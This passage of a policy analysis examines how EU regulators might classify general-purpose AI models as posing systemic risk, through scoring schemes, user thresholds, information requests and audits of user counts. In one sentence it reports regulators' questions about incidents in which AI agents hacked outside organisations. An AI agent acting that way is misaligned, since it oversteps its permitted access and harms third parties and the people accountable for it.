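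A weighted score combines several indicators into one number, so a regulator can rank models and increase their providers' duties in steps. However, the choice of weights can decide the result.

Regulators can judge each case from a list, as the Commission does under Annex XIII. This lets them consider facts that are hard to express as numbers, such as hospitals' lack of a tested fallback. The process is slow and its results are hard for providers to predict, so it works best for a few unusual models. Regulators can also combine designs. The AI Act uses a presumption based on computation and a list for everything else, while bank supervisors use a score that they can overrule.

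### How bank supervisors score systemic importance

The bank score is the most developed example. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, uses it to identify banks whose failure would damage the world economy. The method in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* has 13 indicators in five categories, and each category has a weight of 20%:

- size;
- activity across borders;
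- interconnectedness, which covers what a bank owes to other financial firms and what they owe to it;
- substitutability, which covers payments and other services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere;
- complexity, which covers holdings that would make a failed bank slow and expensive to wind up.

For each indicator, supervisors compare the bank with a sample that includes the 75 largest banks in the world:

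indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample

A bank that handles 3% of the sample's payments scores 300 for payments. Supervisors average the indicators within each category, giving most of them equal weight, and then average the five categories. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as systemically important. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists five "buckets" above that threshold, each 100 points wide. Banks in the lowest bucket must hold extra capital worth 1% of their risk-weighted assets, and those in the highest must hold 3.5%.

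The Committee caps one category, substitutability, at 500 points. It added the cap after finding in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments and similar services. The invented bank below shows how much difference the cap can make.

| Category | Share of the sample | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 | 300 |
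| Cross-border activity | 4% | 400 | 400 |
| Interconnectedness | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Substitutability | 12% | 1,200 | 500 |
| Complexity | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Overall | | 440 | 300 |

The cap moves this bank from the fourth bucket to the second and cuts its extra capital from 2.5% to 1.5%. Even with equal weights, a category in which one bank is far ahead of the others can dominate that bank's total. In *Global systemically important banks* (2018), the Basel Committee planned to look for an alternative that would let it remove the cap, but the cap still applies. A regulator of AI models should hesitate to copy it, because such a score ought to identify, among other things, a model that hospitals cannot replace.

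Because the scores are shares, the threshold moves with the market. In the size category, 130 points corresponded to about €860 billion of exposures at the end of 2013 and about €1,460 billion at the end of 2024. A share avoids the drift that affects the AI Act's fixed figure of 10,000 business users. But because the shares always add up to the same total, no score would rise if every bank doubled its risky business in the same year.

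The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. Supervisors may overrule the result only in exceptional cases and on documented evidence. The Committee demands a stronger justification from a home supervisor for lowering a bank's capital requirement than for raising it. The Committee says this is because it sets minimum standards, but the rule also makes it harder for a country to protect its own banks.

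The results are fairly stable. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the list that the Financial Stability Board released on 25 November has the same 29 banks as the year before. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, the Japanese group MUFG moved down one, and the top bucket was empty. The Basel Committee wants the rising capital charge to discourage banks from becoming more systemically important. An AI provider could respond to a similar charge by turning users away or sending hospitals to a rival, so a regulator would first have to decide whether it wanted that.

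### A score for three AI models

Suppose three models divide a market. The first three rows of the table show their shares, and the last three show the scores that different weights produce.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of end-users | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Share of business customers | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of critical functions | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Score with equal weights | 33.3 | **36.7** | 30 |
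| Score with 60% on end-users and 20% on each other indicator | **44** | 34 | 22 |
| Score with 60% on critical functions and 20% on each other indicator | 24 | 34 | **42** |

Each model ranks first under a different set of weights. A scores higher than B whenever end-users get more than 40% of the weight, however the regulator divides the rest, because A's score minus B's is 50*w* − 20, where *w* is the weight on end-users. C overtakes B when critical functions get more than about 45% of the weight, if the other two indicators share the remainder equally.

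The weights express a view about which harm matters most, so no calculation can show which weights are right. Someone worried about chatbots gradually influencing public opinion has reason to put most of the weight on end-users, while someone worried about hospitals failing on the same day has reason to put it on critical functions. A regulator should choose the weights before it knows which companies they will favour, then publish the scores under several sets of weights. With a cut-off of 32, B would qualify in all three rows, so its status would not depend on the choice of weights. A would fail in the last row, and C would qualify only there.

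An average also lets a low share on one indicator hide a high share on another. With equal weights and a cut-off of 35, only B qualifies, although C supports 60% of all critical functions. If the regulator instead examined more closely any model with more than 55% on any one indicator, it would pick A and C but not B. This second rule is easier to defend when each indicator points to a different harm. For example, low consumer use of a model doesn't reduce the harm to a hospital that loses access to it.

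When scores are based on shares, one provider's mistake can change the scores of other providers' models. Suppose the market has a reported total of 100 million end-users, and A's provider finds that it has counted 10 million of them twice. Correcting the total to 90 million raises B's score with equal weights from 36.7 to 37.8, although nothing about B has changed. The Basel Committee warns of the same effect when a bank corrects its data. A model near the cut-off could gain or lose its status because of an error in another provider's data.

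### Why maturity cannot simply be added

Technology readiness would fit badly into such a sum because its weight would have to be either positive or negative, while a more mature technology can mean more risk or less, as explained in the discussion of maturity.

Readiness levels are also hard to average because they are ranks. The step from level 3 to level 4 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9, and level 8 is not twice as mature as level 4. A model with applications at levels 2 and 9 would have the same average, 5.5, as a model with applications at levels 5 and 6. The average would hide the first model's experimental use, which may need urgent attention.

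Maturity also gives some indication of how likely a failure is, which the bank score excludes by design. A regulator could keep the two separate by using the score to decide which models to examine and the evidence of maturity to decide what to examine them for. If a model supports many critical functions and nobody has measured its error rate in them, the first task is to measure it. If the error rate is known to be low, it may be more useful to examine whether anyone still checks the model's work.

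Some components of maturity could be included in a score because they are amounts that can be converted to shares. One is the number of outputs in critical functions that no person checks. A model that produced half of all such outputs in the market would score 50, and a higher score would always be worse.

### Choosing the numbers

Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds for user numbers. An operator, meaning an organisation that lets people use models, would have to report its user numbers once they pass the lower threshold. Once a model's user numbers pass the higher threshold, called the trigger, its reach would become a relevant factor in judging its systemic risk. They expect a plausible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which they think would cover hundreds of operators, and suggest a trigger in the millions.

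The reporting threshold would be based on an operator's total users across all its general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to a threshold based on revenue or staff because a small company can serve many people. They also want to set the threshold where most operators can tell immediately whether they are above it.

These figures are guesses, as Röttger and colleagues make clear, since nobody knows how many operators there are or how many users each one has. They expect a power law, a pattern in which a few operators serve most users and a long tail of others serve very few. But power laws can be steep or flat, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose that the largest operator has 100 million users in the EU. In a steep pattern, the operator in position *k* might have 100 million ÷ *k*^1.5 users, which gives the fourth largest 12.5 million. In a flatter one, it might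 have 100 million ÷ *k*, which gives the fourth largest 25 million. If models follow the same patterns as operators, the thresholds would have these effects:

| Threshold | Number above it, steep pattern | Number above it, flatter pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 users | 736 | 20,000 |
| 1 million users | 21 | 100 |
| 5 million users | 7 | 20 |

Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of operators to report, but a reporting threshold of 5,000 would lead to that number only if the pattern is steep. If the pattern is flatter, the regulator would receive 20,000 files a month.

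Röttger and colleagues also suggest adjusting the reporting threshold later so that it captures, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest operators. In the steep pattern, about 60 operators would serve 90% of users, and the smallest of them would have around 215,000 users. The hundredth largest operator would have 100,000. Both figures are far above "thousands", so a regulator that cared only about the total number of users could exempt most small operators from reporting.

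Röttger and colleagues would have reporting begin several months before exact thresholds or duties are set, to find out which pattern is right. Someone would still have to decide who reports during the trial. A provisional threshold of 100,000 users would be a cautious start, because the regulator could lower it if the first reports showed that many users were missing.

A few months of data can go out of date quickly when use is growing as fast as ChatGPT's. The Digital Services Act ties its threshold of 45 million users to a tenth of the EU's population, which adjusts for population growth, but AI use is growing much faster. To cover only the most widely used models, a regulator would need to review the threshold every year or define it as a share of all users.

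### Models that hover near the line

With monthly reports and a threshold of 10 million users, a model with 10.2, 9.7, 10.1 and 9.8 million users in successive months would change status every month. Its provider would hardly have time to finish a risk assessment before the duty to make one lapsed.

Averaging removes much of this noise but delays the response to growth. If a model's users increase by 10% a month, a three-month average is about 9% below the latest monthly figure, and a six-month average is about 20% below it. A regulator could instead set different thresholds for entry and exit. A model might qualify at 10 million users and lose its status only after falling below 8 million. The model in the example would then keep its status throughout.

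Another option is to require a minimum period before a status can be removed. Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, a service keeps its status until it has spent a full year below the threshold. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and according to the Commission's guidelines it must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A fall in users would presumably be one. Röttger and colleagues suggest a similar rule for reporting, under which an operator would continue to report until it could show that it no longer met the threshold.

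A reach trigger might sensibly apply once a model averages 10 million users over three months, and stop applying after twelve months below 8 million. The slow exit burdens a provider more than the quick entry, but a model that has lost a fifth of its users may still be in thousands of products.

These rules would not stop a provider from splitting its users, 6 million each, between two nearly identical models, but the Commission's broad definition of a single model would count the two as one in many such cases.

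### User thresholds in other laws

Several laws already use the number of users to decide who has extra duties. They differ enormously in where they draw the line.

Older summaries of California's AI Transparency Act, which covers AI-generated images, video and audio, may mislead readers because the state has since removed a user threshold. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the law took effect on 2 August for systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Their providers had to put hidden labels in the content and offer a free tool for detecting it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the state abolished the threshold on 30 September, with immediate effect. The law now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Other parts of the law have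 their own thresholds. The National Law Review describes one from a 2025 amendment, which covers large online platforms with over two million unique monthly users in the previous 12 months.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a foreign company may have to appoint a local representative if it averaged at least one million daily users in the country over the last three months of the year, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the fine for failing to appoint one at up to 30 million won, about $21,000. California counts each day as a separate violation at $5,000, so a provider there would owe the same amount in just over four days.

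China's rules on human-like chatbots, such as virtual companions, have been in force since 15 July 2026. Article 22, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires a safety assessment when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that providers must also assess a service before launch. The user threshold therefore triggers a second assessment once a service has grown.

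| Law | User threshold | Consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | The Commission designates the service, which then has stricter duties | In force |
| California AI Transparency Act | Formerly more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Labels and a detection tool | Threshold abolished; the duties cover smaller systems too |
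| South Korea AI Basic Act | 1 million average daily users in South Korea | A foreign company appoints a local representative | In force |
| China's rules on human-like chatbots | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | A safety assessment and a report to the provincial authority | In force |

The EU's threshold is about 10% of its population, South Korea's about 2% and China's lower threshold about 0.007%. The duties attached to each threshold explain some of the gap, since an assessment report costs much less than the full set of duties for a very large platform. The type of harm probably explains more. A companion chatbot can badly hurt a single lonely user, so it makes sense to assess it before it has many users. A fake video from an obscure program can deceive as many people as one from a famous program, which is a good argument for California's decision to drop its threshold.

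All these laws count the users of a service or a company rather than the users of a model across the products that contain it, so a regulator cannot simply use one of their numbers for the AI Act.

Other thresholds are based on computation or revenue. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The presumption of high-impact capabilities begins at 10^25 operations. In addition to its user threshold, South Korea's rule on local representatives has revenue thresholds of 1 trillion won in total (about $662 million) or 10 billion won from AI services (about $6.6 million).

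| Threshold | When the figure is known | What it usually describes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training ends | A model | A middling model on which many hospitals depend |
| Revenue | After the financial year | A company | Free and downloaded models |
| Users | After release | A service | A dangerous model with few users |

All three go out of date. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with 10^25 operations. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the threshold may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

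### Can reach alone justify designation?

The AI Act has two passages that are hard to reconcile on whether the Commission could designate a model with middling capabilities as posing systemic risk if every hospital in a country used it for discharge letters. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, while Recital 111, in the European Commission's official text, adds "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

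Besides the recital, the wording of Article 51 supports the case for designation. It allows the Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, and the words "or an impact" would seem to have no purpose if a model always needed the capabilities. Annex XIII also requires the Commission to consider business users and end-users, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that taking reach into account is legally feasible. However, they propose reach as one criterion among others, which is easier to defend than using reach alone.

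On the other side, the definition is in an article and the "or" is in a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override a law's articles. The "or" is also probably left over from the Council Presidency's draft.

The Commission's guidelines support both sides. They allow a provider to avoid classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, on the grounds that systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. On that reasoning, a model without them cannot present a systemic risk. But the guidelines add that the Commission may still designate such a model later under Annex XIII, which could mean that reach is enough, or only that the model might improve.

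The most convincing reading is probably that reach can be decisive in classifying a model close to the frontier but cannot by itself justify classifying a mediocre one as a systemic risk. This reading gives the words "or an impact" some effect without making the definition meaningless. It would also cover old but popular models. The Commission does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, so a model that was among the best two years ago may have fallen behind while gaining many more users.

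The Commission would have a stronger case on the hospital model if it could connect the risk to something the model does as well as the most advanced models. The model might be mediocre at mathematics and programming but match them at summarising medical records, and hospitals might have adopted it for that reason. The definition of high-impact capabilities does not say whether a model must match the most advanced models at everything. A provider would certainly contest this argument, and no court has yet ruled on it.

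### Impact or capability as the basis for stricter rules

Legislators could base stricter rules on impact, whatever the present law allows. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued for this in *Drawing Lines* (2023), while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Bommasani reasoned that society cares about a model's effects, and that computation is only a rough proxy for them. Rules based on demonstrated impact would cover a widely used model even if it was cheap to train, and would exempt an expensive model that hardly anyone uses.

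The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group of academics prepared for the state's governor in June 2025, was more cautious. It called computation the most attractive measure of a model's cost but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. It described thresholds based on observed impact as promising but difficult in practice. Bommasani was one of the report's lead writers, so the two texts are not fully independent.

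Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, gives another reason not to rely on general ability alone. A model that scores below the leading models on general tests may still help someone carry out a cyberattack, or be risky because of where and how widely people use it. Vanschoren would therefore combine capability thresholds with tests for specific harms. To save money, the most expensive tests would apply only to models above a certain level of capability or intended for high-risk fields.

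The best argument for capability thresholds is that they can apply before a model is released. A provider plans its computation before a large training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10^25 operations. Safety tests can then take place before release. Users can be counted only after release, and the decision takes longer still. It took eleven months for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. At a growth rate of 10% a month, a model with 10 million users would have more than 28 million after such a delay. Any threshold based on users would apply too late to a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

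Capability thresholds also affect few companies, because few can afford the largest training runs. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that under a reach criterion, regulators would need expertise in social harms such as bias as well as in dangerous capabilities. They add that rules aimed at bias could be contentious in places where people consider it a political matter.

These arguments favour using capability as the indicator for harms that a single user could cause, and using reach for harms that grow with use. A law could use both indicators, and the AI Act partly does, but it attaches the same duties to both. Röttger and colleagues examined the duties in the third draft of the Code of Practice and found most of them general enough to help with risks from reach. For example, a provider could include tests for bias in its report on a model. But the researchers considered some duties, such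 as protecting a model's parameters from theft, relevant mainly to dangerous capabilities.

A separate tier for widely used models could require providers to measure error rates in critical functions, give notice before withdrawing a model, and promptly report long outages. Unlike a change to the thresholds, adding these duties would probably need the Parliament and the Council to amend the law. Under the current rules, the provider of the mediocre hospital model would have to protect its parameters from theft, even if anyone could download a better model for free.

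## Collecting and checking the data

A threshold for user numbers is useful only if a regulator can obtain and check the numbers. Several organisations each hold part of the information. For example, a hospital may buy software that drafts discharge letters from a start-up, which runs it on another company's model through a cloud platform. The platform knows how many tokens the start-up paid for, the start-up knows how many doctors use the software, and only the hospital knows whether doctors still read the letters, while the model's developer may have none of this information.

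### Who holds each figure

| Holder | What it knows | What it usually cannot see | Who can demand the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | API accounts, users of its own apps, tokens for each version | Its customers' customers, downloaded copies | The European Commission, to check compliance with the AI Act |
| Cloud host | Business accounts, tokens and bills for each model it sells | How many people use its customers' products | Nobody under the AI Act's rules for models, unless the host is also the model's provider |
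| Application maker | Its users and the models that answer them | Which of its users also use rival apps | National authorities or the AI Office, to check compliance |
| Business user | Critical functions, error rates, human checks, fallbacks | Often, which model it is using | Supervisors of its sector, if they have such powers |

National authorities supervise most AI systems. According to PPC Land, the AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, with some exceptions. It would therefore supervise an assistant that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would generally supervise a start-up's app built on that model.

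Cloud hosts are the largest gap in data collection. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models themselves, so the Commission can question them as providers of those models. But it would struggle to use that power to ask Amazon which firms use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's platform.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could engage with model providers only informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In March, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

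Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can now request the documents a provider must keep and anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". A request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusal is itself punishable and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

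Article 91's wording about compliance could limit the Commission's power to request user numbers. If the Commission has already classified a model as having systemic risk, the provider must assess that risk, and the number of users is relevant to the assessment. But the provider of an unclassified model has no duty to report that it has many users. The Commission must consider user numbers when it decides whether to designate such a model, but that decision does not depend on whether the provider has complied with anything. A provider could therefore argue that Article 91 does not cover a request made only to inform a designation decision.

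The scientific panel may offer a way around this problem. Under Article 91(3), the Commission can request information that the panel needs for its tasks, and one of those tasks is to advise on which models have systemic risk. But Article 91(3) refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", which contains the criteria for choosing its members. The tasks are in Article 68(3). This is probably a drafting error, but a provider could use it to resist a request.

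The European Commission's *Article 92* separately allows the AI Office to evaluate models when information requests have not been enough to assess compliance, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model that is already classified. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that evaluators' access can include the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

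An evaluation is a poor way to count a model's users but a much better way to measure how often the model makes a certain mistake. The model's parameters contain no record of who uses it, and although the hosting infrastructure may hold usage logs, evaluators' access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A regulator can combine the error rate from an evaluation with user numbers from elsewhere.

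Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the monthly user reports they propose. Article 91 looks like a weak basis because it covers requests to model providers for a stated purpose, whereas these reports would come regularly from hundreds of organisations, many of which have never developed a model. A permanent scheme would probably require new legislation, though the Commission could try a voluntary version first.

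Under Article 24(3) of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can require a service to provide an updated user figure, an explanation of the calculation and the data behind it, so the Commission need not rely on published figures. The AI Act has no equivalent for models.

### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

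The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects of the EU's requests to AI developers included protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

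None of these accounts mentions user numbers. The question about monitoring could have led some providers to supply them, but a company can describe its monitoring in detail without revealing how many people use its model. The same is true of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that Virkkunen discussed in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, and the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

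The AI Office may have had more urgent work for its staff than counting users. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. If 300 operators (organisations that let people use models) each sent a monthly report, the Office would receive 3,600 reports a year, or 90 for each employee working on AI safety.

### What the Code requires after release

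Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to monitor their models after release. Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues calls for information on a model's capabilities, tendencies, effects and "affordances" (the circumstances that determine what a model can do in practice). The third draft listed user numbers among these affordances, so a signatory could reasonably read the measure as including them, though it does not expressly require a count.

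Its suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, searching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A company that offers its model in its own product must also monitor the model there. This should work reasonably well for OpenAI and ChatGPT, but much less well for a model that people mostly use through other companies' software.

Each signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it. The report must explain the company's assumptions about use and list the versions on the market. A company could meet these requirements without giving any numbers, for example by writing that customers mainly use its model for programming and office work.

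The rules for updates are also weaker for old but popular models. Signatories generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. A model that is no longer one of the most capable needs an update only if something has undermined the case that its risks are acceptable, such as a material change in how people use it. If a two-year-old model gains 1 million users a month for a year, no single month's growth may look material, even though the total increase is 12 million. The AI Office could avoid this problem by asking signatories to treat, for example, a 25% rise in users since the last report as material.

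Not every provider has signed. Tech Policy Press names Meta as one that has not, and many companies host or adapt Meta's open-weight models.

### Studies by the model companies

Some of the best evidence on use comes from companies that study their own users' conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations by subject, so no researcher had to read them. The share of non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. By July 2025, about 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week.

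These figures help connect reach to particular harms. About 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. If that share applied to all 18 billion weekly messages, about a billion would be in this category. However, the study covered only consumer accounts, so it would not include a hospital with a business subscription. It also left out people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

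Anthropic's Economic Index uses a program called Clio to study conversations with Claude. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and reports only groups large enough to protect individual users' privacy. Anthropic then matches the conversations to a US government list of work tasks. In September 2025, it added records from its API. In about 77% of these, people handed over a task to be done automatically, compared with about half of chatbot conversations.

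The minimum group size protects privacy but can hide the uses that matter most for systemic risk. If a few hospitals used Claude to check drug doses, their requests might be counted in a larger group called "medical questions" or left out of the results. The Index also mostly publishes shares, so a reader cannot tell whether a category with a stable 5% share has grown tenfold along with Claude's overall use. In both companies' studies, the company that might face stricter rules decides what to publish.

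### Outside measurements

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, can compare models directly. Its study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, *State of AI* (2025), covered more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models' share had reached about a third by late 2025. But most large firms buy directly from model providers or cloud platforms and don't appear in OpenRouter's data. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, which makes them a particularly bad sample for measuring dependence.

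Web-traffic companies such as Similarweb estimate visits from panels of internet users and other sources. Cloudflare ranks AI services by how often people's devices look up their internet addresses. Both methods can reveal a sudden change in a chatbot's popularity without its owner's help, but they can't identify the model behind a website. They also miss most API use because it takes place between servers.

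Companies could fill many of these gaps by publishing more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores them on how much they disclose. In its third edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and what effects this had. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed the questions and the set of companies, so the fall does not reflect a decline in openness alone.

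### Connecting the figures

Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments should connect three kinds of information: which products contain a model and how much they use it, how people use those products, and what harm or benefit results. They point to other industries where authorities already require companies to share such information.

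Linking incident reports to records of which products use which model can help reveal rare faults. For example, three hospitals might each report one wrong drug dose. Two use software from one vendor and the third uses software from another, so neither vendor sees more than two cases. If the reports name the model and its version, an authority can see that all three cases involve the same version. It can then look up which other products contain that version and warn their customers the same day.

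This requires every organisation in the chain to use the same name for a model, and many do not know which model they are using. It also collects sensitive data about hospitals, vendors and their customers in one place. A government could start with a few critical sectors and require only the product, model version and number of affected organisations, which would be enough for the warning in this example.

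### How user figures go wrong

The Digital Services Act has already led to several disputes over user counts, and similar disputes are likely for AI models.

Zalando, an online fashion shop, had reported more than 83 million monthly users in the EU. It argued that only about 30 million should count, because the law covered only the part of its website where other companies sold their goods. It had calculated the 30 million from those companies' share of sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count all the users, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen the other companies' products. Zalando said it would appeal.

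A similar rule would be useful for chatbots that automatically choose a model for each request. If an operator could not say which users had used a particular model, the regulator would count everyone who might have used it. The operator could lower that count by keeping better records.

Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, reported 33 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, well below the threshold of 45 million. The Commission designated the website anyway, and Aylo responded that the Commission had miscalculated. In 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million, and the Commission said it was checking the number. A figure slightly below a threshold is a good reason to ask for the calculation, though it does not prove manipulation.

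In September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the supervision fees of Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating user numbers in the wrong type of legal act. The Commission would be wise to settle the legal form of a counting method for AI models before relying on the results.

For AI models, four problems seem especially likely:

| Problem | Warning sign | Useful check |
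|---|---|---|
| The operator changes its definition of a user | The count jumps or falls while requests and revenue barely change | Calculate the same month under both definitions |
| The operator splits accounts or moves them to a related company | Several linked companies report numbers just below the threshold | Add up the numbers for companies with the same owner |
| One product uses several versions of a model | Every version is below the threshold but the product is far above it | Count each person once across all versions |
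| Nobody reports copies of an open-weight model | Downloads and hosting capacity grow while reported use stays flat | Ask cloud hosts and application makers |

Splitting is easier to detect across a whole market than in one company's report. In the flatter of the two patterns used earlier to discuss thresholds, about 111 operators would have between 90,000 and 100,000 users, and about 91 between 100,000 and 110,000. If the reporting threshold were 100,000 and the regulator received 150 reports from the lower group in a trial but only 52 from the upper one, some operators would probably be keeping their numbers down. They might be doing so honestly, for instance by closing inactive accounts, so the regulator could use these counts only to decide where to look.

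People inside a company may know more than any statistical test can show. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. It has also opened a European Commission complaints channel for firms that build on other companies' models. These firms can use the channel only for alleged breaches of the rules on model providers, so they could complain about a misleading user count only if it were part of such a breach.

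### A routine for checking a count

The closer a figure is to the threshold, the more carefully a regulator needs to check it. The Commission's designations of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox relied on the companies' own figures, according to PPC Land (2026). These were 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, as Creatives Unite's *Commission* reports. Roblox would fall below the 45 million threshold if 3.5% of its reported users should not have been counted, while for ChatGPT the share would have to be about 72%.

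A check might have four steps:

1. **Test the definition.** The regulator sends every operator the same artificial log of 1,000 invented accounts, of which exactly 640 should count as users. An operator whose software returns 590 is applying a different rule, and the regulator can find out why without seeing any real person's data.
2. **Compare the count with bills or traffic.** An operator that reported 10.4 million users and 375 million requests last month had about 36 requests per user. If it now reports 9.6 million users and 380 million requests, the average has risen to almost 40. Users may have become more active, but the operator may also have changed its count to get below a threshold of 10 million.
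3. **Audit a sample.** An independent auditor checks randomly chosen accounts against the operator's logs, including accounts that the operator left out.
4. **Find a second source.** The regulator compares the result with a survey, a cloud host's records or traffic data.

Excluded accounts matter in an audit because an operator near a threshold gains by reporting too few users. For example, an operator might report 9.9 million users, just under a threshold of 10 million, and exclude another 5 million accounts as inactive. If an auditor checks 1,000 of the excluded accounts and finds that 40 were active, the report is missing about 200,000 users, give or take 60,000. The corrected count is between 10.04 and 10.16 million, which puts the model above the threshold. An audit of only the reported users could not have found this error.

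An audit of one operator does not show how many of its users also use the same model through another company's app, or how many copies run on private servers. A second source helps only if it is independent. Some traffic estimates use data that websites supply about their own visitors, so they can repeat a company's mistake. Where the sources still disagree, the regulator should publish a range, which can be enough to show whether a model exceeds a threshold. For example, a model with between 14 and 19 million users is above a threshold of 10 million.

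### Which duties help with harms from reach

Checking a count is worthwhile only if the resulting decision leads to useful duties. Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties, which help with some harms from wide use much more than with others.

| Duty | Small effects that add up | Failures at many organisations at once |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Helps if the tests cover bias and ordinary errors | Helps find shared errors, but not outages |
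| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Helps if the provider treats the harm as systemic | The same |
| Report serious incidents | Little help, because there may be no single event to report | Helps after deaths or severe disruption |
| Protect the model and its hardware | Little help | Helps against sabotage, but not against ordinary faults |

Tests for bias are best suited to detecting gradual harm. Röttger and colleagues note that attempts to provoke a model into misbehaving are less useful here. A chatbot's political slant may be obvious across thousands of ordinary conversations even if nobody tries to provoke it.

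Incident reports are more useful for sudden harm, though the Code's deadlines leave gaps. A signatory must report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within two days if the model contributed to "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that closed hospitals' booking systems for four hours might not count as irreversible, because the systems came back. A provider can also report only what it knows about, so a hospital or its software vendor would first have to realise that the model was involved.

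The Code exempts signatories from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one already available for download, although Article 55 has no such exception. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download a better model, but less so for sabotage. Someone who secretly altered a model that 400 hospitals used to check drug doses could harm patients at all of them, even if better models were free to download. For widely used models, it would be better to waive only the measures against theft.

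Designating a widely used but weaker model would therefore give the Commission tests, a risk assessment and incident reports, but not a regular user count, reports of ordinary outages or advance notice before the provider withdrew the model. Designation makes most sense when the main danger is wrong or biased answers. It would do much less for hospitals whose main problem is that they cannot work without the model.

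Designation would also make information easier to obtain. Once a model is classified, the AI Office can evaluate it specifically to investigate systemic risks, and can more easily argue that it needs user numbers to check the provider's risk assessment. But the Commission needs some of the same information to justify designating the model. For now, the Commission would have to rely on published figures, outside estimates and what providers choose to share. It describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", so the AI Office could begin by asking for user numbers in those discussions.
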